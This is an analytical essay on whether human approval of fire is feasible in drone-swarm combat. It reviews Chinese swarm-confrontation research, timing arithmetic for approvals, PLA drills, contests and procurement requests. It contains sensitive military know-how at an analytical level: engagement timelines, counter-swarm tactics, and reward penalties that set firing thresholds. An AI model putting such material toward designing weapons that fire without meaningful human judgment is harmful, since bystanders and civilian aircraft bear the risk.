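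Claims that software is fast enough for combat need similar care. In May 2026 a team at Northwestern Polytechnical University published HG-STR, an algorithm that lets fixed-wing drones search a battlefield and attack what they find. Chen (2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, relayed the paper's claim that no earlier algorithm had killed every target while keeping up with modern warfare. DroneXL (2026) urged heavy scepticism about the perfect kill rate because it came from a simulation. *Collaborative decision-making for UAV swarm confrontation based on reinforcement learning* (2025) also bases its claim of real-time performance on simulations. Such results show that the calculations need not delay the fight, but they don't show how long the fight would last.

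### The hawks that won in 5.3 seconds

Engineers at Beihang University wanted to simulate clashes between drone swarms in real time. According to The Wall Street Journal, they trained the defending drones to pick out and destroy the most vulnerable attackers, as hawks do with prey, and trained the attackers to dodge as doves do. With five drones on each side, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. The engineers received a patent for the research in April 2024. The newspaper calls the test a simulation, so the result doesn't establish how long a real fight would last.

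The paper behind the report is probably Ruan, Sun and colleagues (2023), *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense*, which came from Beihang four months before the patent. The "pigeon" in its title could also be translated as "dove", since Chinese uses the same word for both. The paper models flight with six degrees of freedom (movement in three directions and rotation about three axes), which fits the newspaper's remark that the simulation reflected how drones actually fly. Another Beihang paper, *Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method* (2024), also simulates eagles against pigeons, but it appeared a month after the patent and is a weaker match.

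In Ruan and colleagues' game, the attackers head for a target much as homing pigeons head for their loft. The defenders choose which attackers to pursue and try to catch them before they reach it. They make these decisions among themselves, without waiting for a central controller. The researchers also calculate how long interceptions take and map the zone in which the defence wins. A commander could use such a map before a battle to decide how far from the target the interceptors should wait.

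Such a test requires little equipment. For an earlier patent application, *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method* (2021), Beihang University engineers simulated 50 red drones defending a base against 50 blue drones trying to strike it. They used MATLAB, a mathematical software package, on one computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. The software scores each combination of attacking and defending tactics, then varies its choices so that the opponent cannot exploit a fixed pattern. None of the method's six steps involves a human operator.

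Duan Haibin, an inventor on that application and a co-author of the hawk-pigeon paper, has also tested hawk-inspired combat outdoors with real drones. *Flight Verification of Multiple UAVs Collaborative Air Combat* (Duan Haibin, Huo and Fan, 2018) reports the flight test, which took place years before the patent and was not the source of the 5.3-second figure.

The 5.3 seconds also depends on how far apart the swarms were when timing began. If the two sides closed at a combined 200 km/h, they would have covered about 294 metres in that time, so even the last pair to meet would have started no more than about 300 metres apart. The same algorithms would have needed much longer if the swarms had started three kilometres apart. The figure therefore covers only the final clash, and a commander might have authorised the defence well before the clash began.

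The fight could also be shorter than 5.3 seconds. Yue and Zhang (2025) claim in *Hawk-rabbit game architecture for unmanned aerial vehicle swarm multi-target defense* that pursuit is more efficient than in the hawk-pigeon game, even when the defenders are unsure what the attackers are aiming for. Real conditions, however, could lengthen the fight. Justin Bradley, an American engineer, told The Wall Street Journal that drones still cannot perceive one another well enough and rely on radio links that an enemy can disrupt. But even if a real clash took three times as long, about 16 seconds, a person could not direct five interceptors through it one decision at a time.

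### How many approvals fit into 108 seconds

Suppose that 48 drones, instead of forty, attack the bridge. The Wall Street Journal reports that one Swarm 1 truck, an earlier Chinese system, can launch that many. The other inputs are assumptions:

- The attackers fly straight at 100 km/h and arrive together.
- The defender detects all of them at 3 km.
- One operator needs ten seconds to approve fire on each drone.
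- The defender's weapons work the moment the operator approves.

At 100 km/h, a swarm of 48 drones detected 3 km away reaches the bridge in 108 seconds, which leaves the operator 2.25 seconds per drone. If each approval takes ten seconds, the operator can approve fire on ten drones, and the other 38 reach the bridge. Approving all 48 would take eight minutes, so the defender would have to detect the swarm more than 13 km away.

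If the commander makes one decision for the whole raid, that decision is weightier and might take 30 seconds. When the commander gives permission, the attackers would still be about 2.2 km away and the defence would have 78 seconds left to act.

The next table keeps the speed at 100 km/h and varies the detection range and the approval time.

| Detection range | Time until arrival | Drones approved at 5 s each | At 10 s each | At 20 s each | Time left after a 30 s raid approval |
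|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 11 s | 2 | 1 | 0 | None |
| 1 km | 36 s | 7 | 3 | 1 | 6 s |
| 2 km | 72 s | 14 | 7 | 3 | 42 s |
| 3 km | 108 s | 21 | 10 | 5 | 78 s |
| 5 km | 180 s | 36 | 18 | 9 | 150 s |
| 10 km | 360 s | 48 | 36 | 18 | 330 s |

If an operator must approve each drone separately, the number he can handle is the detection range divided by the attackers' speed, then divided by the time each approval takes. Doubling the range therefore helps as much as halving the approval time. But an operator who spends five seconds on each drone may only be confirming what the software recommends. Better sensors give him more time without making the check less careful.

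The size of the swarm matters much less when a commander approves the response to a whole raid at once. CCTV has said that several Swarm 1 trucks could together launch up to 200 drones. An operator approving each target separately would have about half a second for each of 200 attackers, but the commander's single decision need not take much longer than it would for a smaller swarm.

Whether there is time for that single decision depends mainly on how early the defender detects the swarm. If the defender first detects it with microphones at 300 metres, 30 seconds is far too long for an approval. Even if radio monitoring picks up the swarm at 2 km, drones flying at 50 metres a second, the highest speed in Sun and colleagues' range, arrive in 40 seconds, leaving ten after the approval. A commander who expects so little warning would have to give permission before the swarm appears.

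Some of the assumptions are too favorable to the defender. If a missile or interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach its target, the operator can approve shots at eight drones in time instead of ten. The commander would still have time to decide.

Other assumptions favor the attacker too much. A single Atlas launcher firing at three-second intervals would need 141 seconds to launch 48 drones. If each drone flew straight to the bridge, they would arrive in a stream almost 4 km long, and one operator could approve engaging about 24 of them. The attacker could avoid this by having the first drones circle until the rest caught up, or by using more launchers.

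The defender could also use more people. Five operators, each responsible for part of the swarm, could approve up to 50 drones in 108 seconds. They would need a reliable way to divide the targets, and a turn by the attackers might force them to start again. Still, in a defence with guns and missiles, the arithmetic is a stronger case against one person approving every target than against a team doing so.

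### Nine seconds between two swarms

Adding operators would not help once two swarms are close together. If the defenders also fly at 100 km/h, the swarms approach each other at 200 km/h. From 500 metres apart they meet in nine seconds, which is too soon for an approval that takes ten.

Faster approval would help a little. An operator who needed only two seconds per decision could make four in the nine seconds before the swarms met. In that time, thirty interceptors may each change course several times, which is too many manoeuvres for anyone to approve individually.

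An order to stop is easier because it can cover every drone at once. If the supervisor needs three seconds to notice a problem and give the order, and the order takes another second to reach the drones, the swarms will have closed by 222 metres before it takes effect. If the problem becomes visible when the swarms are 500 metres apart, the order takes effect at 278 metres, five seconds before they meet. If it only becomes visible at 200 metres, the order comes too late to prevent the first collisions, though it might still prevent a second attack or a pursuit towards the town. In a fight as short as the one in the Beihang simulation, it would prevent very little.

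The launch can happen much earlier. If the interceptors took off as soon as the defender detected the attackers at 3 km, and reached full speed at once, the swarms would meet after 54 seconds, 1.5 km from the bridge. If the commander first took 30 seconds to decide, they would meet about 1.1 km from the bridge. Each second of waiting brings the fight about 14 metres closer. The commander could avoid most of this lost distance by launching the interceptors immediately and deciding whether they may attack while they are in flight.

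Launching the interceptors might take longer than the commander's decision. If the defenders had one launcher that worked at the Atlas interval, it would need 87 seconds to launch thirty interceptors, and the last would leave when the attackers were less than 600 metres from the bridge. To save time, a force might do better to buy more launchers than to remove a 30-second human decision.

On these assumptions, the fight is too fast for a single operator to approve every target, or for anyone to approve every manoeuvre at close range. A commander can always set limits in advance, and has time to approve engaging the raid if the defender detects it early enough. A supervisor can also keep the power to stop the swarm, but that power weakens as the two sides close. Thirty seconds is enough time to give approval, but it may be too short to find out whether the approaching drones are hostile.

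### Whether Chinese authors separate the raid from the shot

The closest thing to this distinction in recent *PLA Daily* articles concerns human soldiers. DroneXL reports that on 2 November 2026 Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute wrote that "time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower" and described how Ukrainian troops use Delta. The troops may strike a target without asking again if it lies inside their assigned area and their superiors have already delegated the authority.

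This resembles raid-level approval, but a Ukrainian soldier still looks at each target and decides whether to fire, whereas software would make that choice in a defending swarm. Also, Xu and Feng were describing another country's army.

Two weeks earlier, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin had proposed that a front-line unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again once conditions settle. A similar rule for a defending swarm would give the swarm wider authority when a raid appeared and withdraw it when the surviving attackers left. Shi and Zhao did not suggest this for machines, and they wanted strategic and campaign operations to stay under central command.

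The proposal was meant to cut delays in the chain of command, which do affect whether there is time for a human decision. If the request to fire on the raid has to pass through three headquarters and each takes 30 seconds, the answer arrives after 90 seconds, when the attackers are 500 metres from the bridge. One human decision fits easily into 108 seconds, but only if somebody close to the fight has the authority to make it.

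Engineers draw some of the distinction when they divide up the technical work. Xue and colleagues treat task planning and manoeuvre as separate stages, but not as decisions that need different kinds of approval. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Method for Collaborative Target Assignment Against Heterogeneous UAV Swarms* automates the choice of which interceptor takes which attacker, excluding unavailable interceptors and preventing two from taking the same target. A commander who had approved the raid could reasonably leave those choices to such software. Sun and colleagues want counter-drone systems to respond more autonomously in emergencies, and elsewhere they call for approval procedures and clear limits on each operator's authority. They do not say which emergency decisions would still need approval.

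The officers' categories, such as Yuan, Gao and Zhang's tactical level, tend to group together decisions that allow very different amounts of time. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, told The Wall Street Journal that Chinese military writers increasingly agree that autonomous systems could outperform people "at a tactical level, for concrete missions". But that level includes both permission to fire on a raid, which may allow a minute, and the choice of an interceptor's next target, which may allow less than a second. Slow human reactions are a good reason to let machines choose targets, but hardly a reason to let them decide whether to fire on the raid when the warning comes early enough for a person to decide.

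## Whether the algorithms can judge a contested fight

Software that picks an interceptor's next target within milliseconds helps the defence only if it picks well. Chinese engineers usually test this by simulating fights and counting how often the side using their software wins. That side often wins, but the engineers also choose the opponent, the sensors and the definition of winning.

### Seven drones against seven

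Fu, Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Attack-defense confrontation strategy of multi-UAV based on APIQ algorithm*, simulated five to seven drones on each side, over an area of 100 by 80 kilometres with four obstacles. Each drone's radar covered a 120-degree arc, out to 6 km for red drones and 7.5 km for blue ones, and drones could share information with friendly drones up to 20 km away. The blue drones flew at up to 340 metres per second, about the speed of sound, and the red ones at up to 300. The simulation therefore resembles a fight between unmanned jets more than an attack on the bridge by small drones.

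The method, APIQ, is a form of reinforcement learning. If seven drones could each choose among five manoeuvres, the team would have 78,125 combinations to compare at every step. APIQ instead estimates a value for each drone's own choices, 35 in this example, and combines these values into one for the team. An "attention" mechanism sets how much each drone counts in the team's value, which helps the training settle on a strategy.

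Fu and colleagues report that APIQ won more often than other algorithms, but their abstract does not give the win rates, identify the other algorithms or describe how the opposing drones chose their moves. APIQ's win rate could have been 95 per cent compared with 60 for the others, or 55 compared with 50.

In the listed settings, each drone's radar range is also its weapons range, so it can fire at an enemy as soon as it detects one. Two drones flying head-on at full speed would close at 640 metres per second, which leaves a red drone about nine seconds between detecting a blue drone and meeting it. A person could do little in that time. But the software's task is easy in one respect. The settings contain only red drones, blue drones and obstacles, so any aircraft that isn't a friend is an enemy.

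In a companion study, *Confront strategy of multi-unmanned aerial vehicle based on ASDDPG algorithm* (2025), the same researchers increased the numbers to ten or fifteen drones a side. They criticised algorithms that let each drone use information from only a fixed number of nearby friendly drones, because the number within radio range keeps changing in a real battle. Their software condenses however many reports arrive into a summary of fixed length. Fu and colleagues claim that it achieves a higher win rate and also does well in situations it did not train on. The evidence is again from simulation, and the abstract gives no figure. The researchers submitted both papers in March 2024, so the work is older than the publication dates suggest.

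### What counts as a win

An earlier study, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Confrontation with High Uncertainty* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reported much fuller results. It split the defence into two layers of software, one that assigns each defender a target and one that steers the defenders. The software also estimates how uncertain its predictions are and reassigns targets more often when the uncertainty is high.

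The software was trained with ten to twenty drones a side and tested with up to 35. Each defender's steering software received the position and velocity of its target, its nearest neighbour and an obstacle, and the paper describes no errors in this information. The attackers were faster but followed one fixed rule that pulled them toward the target and pushed them away from defenders, neighbours and obstacles. They could not learn, and none would sacrifice itself to draw defenders away from the others.

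The next table gives win rates with four moving obstacles, and the total decision time in brackets.

| Drones per side | Two-layer learning | Best method without learning | Single-layer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% (0.9 s) | 86% (8.3 s) | 77% (0.5 s) |
| 20 | 87% (1.9 s) | 80% (25.3 s) | 69% (1.1 s) |
| 35 | 83% (4.2 s) | 75% (88.7 s) | 65% (2.9 s) |

The two-layer method's lead of seven or eight points is probably real. A lead of that size over a hundred fights could be luck, but the method had one at all six swarm sizes in the study. Single-layer learning was the fastest method, but it won less often. With twenty drones a side, it decided in about a second and won 69 per cent of its fights, while a method that took 25 seconds won 80 per cent.

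The definition of winning favors the defenders. They win if they catch more than half of the attackers, so with 20 a side they can win while nine attackers remain free. In the fight that Wu and colleagues illustrate step by step, one attacker is still approaching the target when the defenders win. Under the same rule, the swarm defending the bridge would win if it stopped 21 of the 40 attackers, even if the other 19 then destroyed the bridge.

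Wu and colleagues also tested the software on real robots, three against three, among fixed obstacles. The defenders caught every attacker, which showed that the learned strategy could direct real machines. The test did not show that the machines could find or identify an enemy, because a motion-capture system tracked all the robots and sent their positions to the algorithm.

### Opponents that learn or deceive

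A real attacker would study the defending swarm's habits. Some researchers have given their software harder opponents than Wu and colleagues did. *知识数据协同的多对手智能空中博弈策略设计* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes software developed for a national contest in simulated air combat between teams of aircraft. The software won over 70 per cent of its fights against 12 of the contest's top 16 teams, whose strategies varied in style.

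Beating a dozen rival programs is better evidence than a higher win rate against attackers that follow one rule. Feng and colleagues trained against many opponents because strategies learned from data generalise poorly and are hard to interpret. Still, those wins do not show how the software would do against a rival with time to study it.

One way to test a trained swarm is to train a new opponent solely to beat it. *UC-PSRO* (2026) applied this test to a swarm attacking a defended target in a maritime simulation. The researchers had trained one version of the swarm against an evolving opponent and another against a fixed script. The evolving opponent slowed learning considerably and, within the amount of training they could run, did not clearly reduce how far a specially trained opponent could exploit the swarm. That exploitability was close to zero for both versions, so the result is not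 evidence against training with a script, but it does cast doubt on the assumption that a changing opponent automatically produces a more robust swarm.

*AgilePE* (2026) is more encouraging. Its drones trained against a varied pool of their opponents' earlier strategies and learned to dodge quickly and attack together from the flanks. The researchers also moved the system from simulation to real drones.

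Deception goes further than a change of manoeuvres, because it can mislead the defenders about what kind of encounter they are in. Six attackers at the bridge might copy the flight of delivery drones until they are 300 metres away, or send false identification codes. The published settings of the APIQ study include no decoys or false identities, and neither do Wu and colleagues' rules, so a high score in either simulation is little evidence of how the software would cope with them.

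### Judgments that the rules already contain

The win rate measures how well software pursues a goal that somebody has already chosen. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Method for Collaborative Target Assignment Against Heterogeneous UAV Swarms* states its aim as "using swarms to counter swarms". It starts with an intercepting group and a target group, and the software matches members of one to members of the other. Before this matching begins, someone or something has decided that the target group is hostile.

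The designers also determine how readily the software fights. *Collaborative decision-making for UAV swarm confrontation based on reinforcement learning* describes a reward that made the drones' strategies more aggressive. More aggressive drones may well win more simulated fights, but a commander near a disputed border might want them to be less aggressive.

When civilian drones are nearby, the reward the designers choose determines how certain the swarm must be before it fires. Suppose they give the swarm one point for destroying an attacker and take away ten for destroying a civilian drone. If *p* is the chance that a given drone is hostile, firing gains *p* points on average and loses 10 × (1 − *p*). Firing is worthwhile only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the penalty is 100 points, the threshold rises to about 99 per cent. The software can estimate *p* and apply the threshold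 far faster than a person, but running more simulated fights cannot settle whether the penalty should be ten points or a hundred. That depends on what the drone may be carrying, how important the bridge is and whether the two countries are at war.

In Wu and colleagues' game, the approaching group is never harmless, so the defenders gain nothing by concluding that it is. In a real crisis, the best decision may be to let the group pass and see what it does. A swarm trained only on fights would have no practice recognising such a case, so either someone must make that decision before releasing the swarm, or the designers must add peaceful encounters to the training.

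### From the simulator to the air

Flying the software in real aircraft can reveal faults that a simulation hides. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that the team struggled in its first flights and could not tell whether the controller was failing or the interceptor could not perceive its target well enough. To separate the two problems, they replaced the target with a virtual one at a known position. The interceptor then flew through that point in five of six attempts.

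Those flights showed that the controller could steer a real aircraft, but they didn't require the interceptor to find anything. They also exposed differences between training and flight. The simulation stopped when the interceptor reached its target, but the real aircraft flew on, then turned aggressively to find the target again. In a swarm, such a turn could take it into the path of a friendly aircraft. The controller had also received data 40 to 50 times a second in simulation, but only 10 to 20 times a second in earlier flight tests.

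Fights between a few real machines have shown other weaknesses. In a ground-vehicle test in *Rule-Based Conflict-Free Decision Framework in Swarm Confrontation* (2025), one blue vehicle made decisions quickly enough but kept switching between chasing and escaping until a red vehicle destroyed it. A human supervisor might have noticed the switching, but probably too late to save the vehicle.

Chinese engineers have flown large swarms. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation*, list flights of 67, 119 and 200 fixed-wing drones in 2016 and 2017. In 2018 another group flew drones that divided up targets, tracked them and encircled them, using rules based on wolf behaviour. Zhao, Yu and colleagues do not describe any of the Chinese trials as a fight between two swarms. Their list covers trials up to 2020, so later trials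 may have included one.

### Birds, bad weather and weak standards

Even when the sensors detect an object, the software may not recognise it. Small drones and birds can be similar in size, altitude and speed, and rain and fog obscure the cameras' view.

Zhao and colleagues write with unusual directness that swarm testing has unclear indicators, vague standards and outdated methods. Their survey of possible measures includes false and duplicate tracks and whether a swarm tells friend from foe. For image-recognition software, it lists the background, the size of the target, the camera angle, the lighting and anything blocking the view, so engineers evidently know that these conditions matter. But its measures for fighting as a team are the share of attacks stopped, the share of the swarm's own drones that survive and the share of targets destroyed, so a swarm could score perfectly on all three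 even if it shot down a rescue helicopter.

Another Chinese survey, *Research progress in decision-making for unmanned intelligent swarm system and control* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2024), lists adapting to changing environments, interpretability and safety among the main problems still to solve.

Even good recognition software can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose the software at the bridge correctly flags 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of birds. During a raid with forty attackers and 200 birds, it would flag about forty attackers and two birds. The defence might waste two interceptors, which is tolerable. On a quiet day with 1,000 birds and a single hostile drone, the same software would probably flag the drone, along with about ten birds, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

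The same software could therefore be safe to use during a raid and dangerous on an ordinary day. The recognition rate does not account for whether an attack is under way, but a commander who knows that one is can supply that information once for the whole raid.

### When a person would do no better

Defenders of autonomy reasonably answer complaints about recognition errors by saying that a supervisor who relies on the same sensors would make the same mistakes. A person cannot tell a bird from a drone when both return the same echo and the person has no other source of information and no time to find one, as in the last seconds before two swarms meet. The person may even do worse than the algorithm because of fatigue or a delayed display.

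The reply is much weaker while the swarms are far apart, because the supervisor then has time to check other sources, for instance by phoning the hospital about its courier drones. Engineers could also give the swarm flight plans, which would remove part of this advantage, but it's harder to supply the software with facts that nobody expected to matter.

A person who sees only the same data as the software can also help if the two make different mistakes. An attacker might paint its drones with a pattern that makes a neural network classify them as birds, while a human would still see a drone. If the software and the person each wrongly identify one harmless object in twenty as hostile, and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree reduces the rate to one in 400. The rate stays at one in twenty if they always make the same errors.

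Requiring two algorithms to agree, however, lets more attackers through. If each correctly recognises 95 per cent of attackers, and their errors are again independent, both will recognise only about 90 per cent. About two more attackers in every forty would then get past the check than with one algorithm alone. A commander might accept that in a crisis but not in the middle of a war.

A 2025 Chinese review of drone combat methods, *无人机博弈对抗方法研究综述*, makes a different argument for autonomy, that drones need to decide for themselves because jamming and extreme weather limit what ground control stations can do. But losing the link to a supervisor does not improve the swarm's recognition.

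### A trial that could settle the question

The most useful test would fly two real swarms against each other and let the attackers do whatever they liked within safety limits. American military academies have held a similar contest, the Swarm Challenge, which *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes. Each team had up to 25 drones with mock weapons and tried to destroy the other team's drones and control territory in the air. Mock weapons let teams repeat a fight many times without losing their aircraft.

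The small indoor test in *Project SCOUT* (2026) shows the value of a human opponent. One autonomous drone guarded a boundary against an intruder whose pilot moved it sideways and up and down to shake off the defender's tracking. The researchers judged success qualitatively and gave detailed perception statistics for one representative flight of 104.53 seconds. That may be enough for an early prototype, but a force deciding whether to remove its human supervisors would need to know how often the defence failed.

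In tests of the swarm at the bridge, the attacking team should be able to watch earlier rounds and change its tactics between and during rounds. Some rounds should include birds, friendly drones, couriers and jamming. Others should have no attack, to test whether the defenders can hold their fire. The same defending swarm should fight some rounds alone, some after a person has approved firing on the raid, and some under a supervisor who can stop it. The organisers would then publish how many attackers got through and how many harmless aircraft the swarm "destroyed" under each arrangement.

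Showing that a swarm rarely attacks harmless aircraft would take many test encounters. If it meets 100 harmless aircraft and attacks none, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. Even then, the result would hold only for aircraft and conditions like those in the tests.

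If the swarm alone stopped more attackers than the supervised swarm and harmed no more bystanders, the argument that a supervisor improves its judgment would fail, at least for fights of that kind, but the argument about who bears responsibility would remain. If the supervised swarm harmed fewer bystanders but let more attackers through, the PLA would have to decide how many bridges it would accept losing to avoid harming one airliner.

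## What drills, contests and purchases show about the human role

In 2025 the Chinese Air Force held its second counter-drone contest, 反无争锋-2025, which resembled part of such a trial. It attracted 109 teams from research institutes inside and outside the military. CCTV News covered it that October, in the same broadcast as Ma Chao's forecast of fully autonomous formations.

### What the Air Force contest automated

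In the algorithm competition, teams could enter one of three tracks: new concepts for stopping drones, software that recognises drones and swarms, and group-against-group games. The third track is swarm-against-swarm combat. Software presumably chose the moves in that track, since the teams were competing with algorithms.

The organisers also held live tests on countering swarms, fights between a red and a blue side, and coordination within a swarm. They set up an interception zone, a take-off zone for the target drones and a post for directing the exercise. CCTV News called these tests 机对机, which can be translated as "machine against machine" but may only mean "aircraft against aircraft", since 机 is also the last character of the Chinese word for drone. The second meaning would include fights between drones steered by people.

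The teams adjusted their equipment using real-time data from the organisers. If the data included the target drones' positions, the defenders did not have to find their attackers. In an earlier contest, the 2023 "Game of Huashan", entrants' algorithms had to coordinate attacks and interceptions from real-time target positions alone, according to a survey of PLA technology contests by CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Bresnick's study. The live tasks were to strike a target, intercept one along its route, encircle one together and, as a demonstration event only, fight a face-to-face duel.

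CCTV News did not report who gave permission to attack in the 2025 tests, whether anyone could stop an interceptor, or how many targets got through. The missing detail about permission is weak evidence for or against human involvement, because everything that took off from the target zone was a target and nobody had to judge whether it was hostile.

The organisers' complaints are more informative. Zhang Shuang of the Air Force Engineering University said that the 2025 contest addressed the difficulty of tracking and identifying drones, inaccurate threat assessment and the complexity of fire control. He did not mention slow human reactions. The organisers of another 2023 contest, "Yuanrong Qihang", did complain about speed, writing in the announcement that CSET translated that counter-swarm systems were slow to complete the cycle from detection to response. They also wrote that these systems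 had too little autonomy and intelligence and handled multiple targets badly.

That announcement is good evidence that some PLA organisers want machines to do more of the work inside the engagement loop, but it doesn't establish that they want to remove human approval.

Some contests can also lead to purchases. The organisers of a 2025 contest on teams of unmanned air, surface and underwater craft promised that advanced equipment emerging from it would get priority in a fast-track procurement scheme. A system that did well without a human approval step could therefore move quickly towards use in a real unit, and someone would then have to decide whether to add that step.

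### Gun crews that lost their targets

When the PLA tested ordinary air defences against a small swarm, people did much more of the work. State television showed the drill on 26 and 27 August 2024. *China's Military Just Tried to Fight a 'Drone Swarm'*, published in The National Interest in September 2024, confirms the year. The most careful description is *Chinese drill against UAV swarm yields limited success*, in which Kadidal, Pandey and Pardhi examined the footage for the defence publisher Janes.

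Kadidal and colleagues counted at least 11 or 12 commercial-type drones, which took off at dawn. A brigade of the 77th Group Army first engaged them with nine gun vehicles: six PGZ-95s with 25 mm cannons and three PGZ-09s with 35 mm guns. The vehicles had radar and electro-optical sensors to help them aim, but according to CCTV they destroyed only 40 per cent of the swarm. Kadidal and colleagues report that destroying even this small swarm took both guns and missiles.

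Forty per cent of 12 drones is about five. With nine vehicles firing, each crew had little more than one drone to target, so a queue of targets waiting for approval can hardly explain the result. Bangkok Post's *China's PLA found 'shooting at drone swarms challenging'* quotes a different explanation from Duan Xiaolong, of the regiment involved. He said the drones were small and fast and kept changing course, "making it easy for gunners to lose their targets".

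His account is a good argument for letting software track the drones and aim the guns, but it has no bearing on who should permit the crews to open fire, because giving permission took no particular speed or eyesight. The guns' age may also have been part of the problem, since one Chinese commentator suggested they were models from the 1990s or 2000s.

Bangkok Post reports the 40 per cent figure as the result of the first round of anti-aircraft fire, while The National Interest treated it as the success rate of the whole exercise. The later missile fire presumably raised the total. Major Cui Yang said that the drill was meant to test the defences at different distances and find problems for later training. State television has more reason to exaggerate successes than failures, so a poor result is fairly believable. The result may also have been useful to the PLA as a warning to other units.

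In an earlier counter-swarm exercise, soldiers of the 73rd Group Army used shoulder-fired missiles, short-range missile systems and towed guns. Janes describes one soldier who used a handheld jammer to force a small drone to land, a clear example of human-in-the-loop defence.

### Drones against drones in the Gobi

By 2026 the PLA was training against larger attacks. *PLA Watch* (Morris, Gao and Cheng 2026) describes a naval drill, shown on CCTV on 4 January, in which one side sent several waves of attack drones at very low altitude and the other responded with shipborne missiles and other interception systems. Morris and colleagues think the most notable change is that drone warfare has become part of the PLA's annual training requirements.

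In a drill shown on 4 October 2026, drones intercepted other drones. Global Times' *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment* describes how a brigade of the 75th Group Army in the Gobi Desert defended itself against a dense swarm that radar had detected flying extremely low. The brigade used lasers and microwaves to break up the swarm's formation, sent interceptor drones after the attackers that got through, and then fired guns at the rest.

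That order could have kept the interceptors clear of the microwaves, but the guns might still have hit any that had not moved away by the last stage. Either a person or software had to decide when to end each stage, and Global Times does not report which.

Jia Jingcheng, a soldier who took part, said that the exercise tested people's ability to assess complex aerial threats and respond to the unexpected, so people still judged the threat at some point. They could have approved the response to the raid as a whole and left the interceptors to choose their own targets, or each interceptor could equally have had its own pilot. Global Times doesn't report how many drones either side used or what share the brigade stopped, so the drill can't be compared with the one in 2024.

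After the first engagement, the exercise controllers declared that the enemy had discovered the brigade's position, so the troops had to withdraw, move and set up their defences again. This part of the drill tested command of the operation, a task that almost every Chinese author would leave to people anyway.

Chinese firms are also offering more automated interceptors. UA.News' *China unveils AI interceptor drones at Beijing forum* (2026), relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reports that an exhibition at a counterterrorism forum included cheap, fast interceptors with AI guidance against small, slow drones. "AI guidance" might include choosing the target, or it might mean only steering the interceptor in the last few seconds of the chase. The exhibition also does not establish that the brigade in the Gobi used this type.

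### The weapons on parade

The lasers and microwaves in the October drill belong to a group of weapons that the PLA paraded through Beijing on 3 September 2025. Xinhua (2025), the state news agency, listed a combined missile and gun system, a high-energy laser and a high-power microwave weapon, and called them an "iron triangle" against drones. An army combined-arms brigade and an air force missile brigade supplied the formation. According to NIDS, Major General Wu Zeke said before the parade that all the equipment on display would be in active service.

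The Gobi drill is better evidence that many units have the weapons than a general's statement before a parade, because a year later a brigade from a third organisation, the 75th Group Army, used the same three types in live-fire training.

None of the three is a defending swarm, and none necessarily requires the crew to leave the engagement. Morris and colleagues report Norinco's claim that its Hurricane 3000 microwave weapon, which was in the parade, can stop small drones and swarms at up to 3 km. If the radar detects a swarm beyond that distance, a commander may have 30 seconds to approve fire before the swarm comes within range. But the 3 km figure comes from Norinco, which has an interest in making the weapon sound impressive.

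### A machine that plans and a person who orders fire

Another Norinco product divides the work between human and machine more clearly. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* describes the Intelligent Precision Strike System, which the firm promoted at the Zhuhai Airshow in November 2024 and the PLA had tried in an exercise. The system sends out drones and uses their data to build a model of the battlefield. It then tracks targets, draws up a strike plan, passes firing information to the weapons and carries out follow-up strikes. According to the video at Norinco's booth, the system did almost all of this autonomously, except for giving the commands to fire.

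This closely matches the concepts that Chen and Stewart reviewed, in which machines handle most tasks but a person must intervene before a physical strike. A product with this arrangement is stronger evidence than an article recommending it. However, the source is an account of a sales video, and Norinco could have emphasised the human order because it expected buyers to ask about it.

How much the person decides depends on what one command covers. An officer might approve each target, or approve a complete plan with a single order. Defense One lists follow-up strikes among the system's functions, and it isn't clear whether a second strike needs a second command. The officer also sees the battle through the system's model. If the software labels an ambulance as a missile launcher, the officer will probably approve the strike unless another source contradicts the label.

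Defense One concludes that the PLA wants autonomous capabilities that "blur the line between human oversight and machine execution". In Norinco's video the two are clearly separate, because a person gives the order to fire. However, it is uncertain whether that person has enough time and independent information to refuse.

The system attacks targets that its drones find, and Defense One doesn't describe any use against swarms. Norinco might not keep the human command in a defence with only a few seconds to act. The command might also be easy to remove, because the software already sends firing information to the weapons and might need very little change to send the order too.

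Some ordinary units are automating target recognition themselves. In its October 2025 broadcast, CCTV News showed a division in Xinjiang that had built drones in its own workshop. The drones could identify targets autonomously and carry out precise demolitions from a distance. CCTV News did not say whether a soldier confirmed the target before a demolition.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

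The PLA writes requests for bids to get equipment, so they are less polished than television footage meant to impress an audience. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They then examined those about command, communications, surveillance and targeting.

One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at the same time, over distances of more than 200 miles (about 320 km). Probasco and colleagues do not report how many operators it would have, or whether "control" means steering the aircraft, giving them tasks or approving their strikes. A single operator could hardly steer 80 aircraft at once.

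Another request was for a system to coordinate autonomous machines using deep reinforcement learning. The system would accept feedback on scheduling by a "human or agent". The translated phrase is unclear, but it seems to allow either a person or software to assign the work.

The PLA also wanted to combine data from different kinds of sensors to track several moving objects at once, including drone swarms. Such a system could help keep people involved in decisions if it gave the commander earlier warning of a raid.

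The requests on targeting follow a similar pattern. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, locating and identifying it, tracking it, choosing the weapon and the moment, engaging, and assessing the result. Probasco and colleagues found that most of the PLA's requests covered the first three steps, and a few covered the last. In this sample, then, the PLA asked for software to inform a decision to fire much more often than for software to make one.

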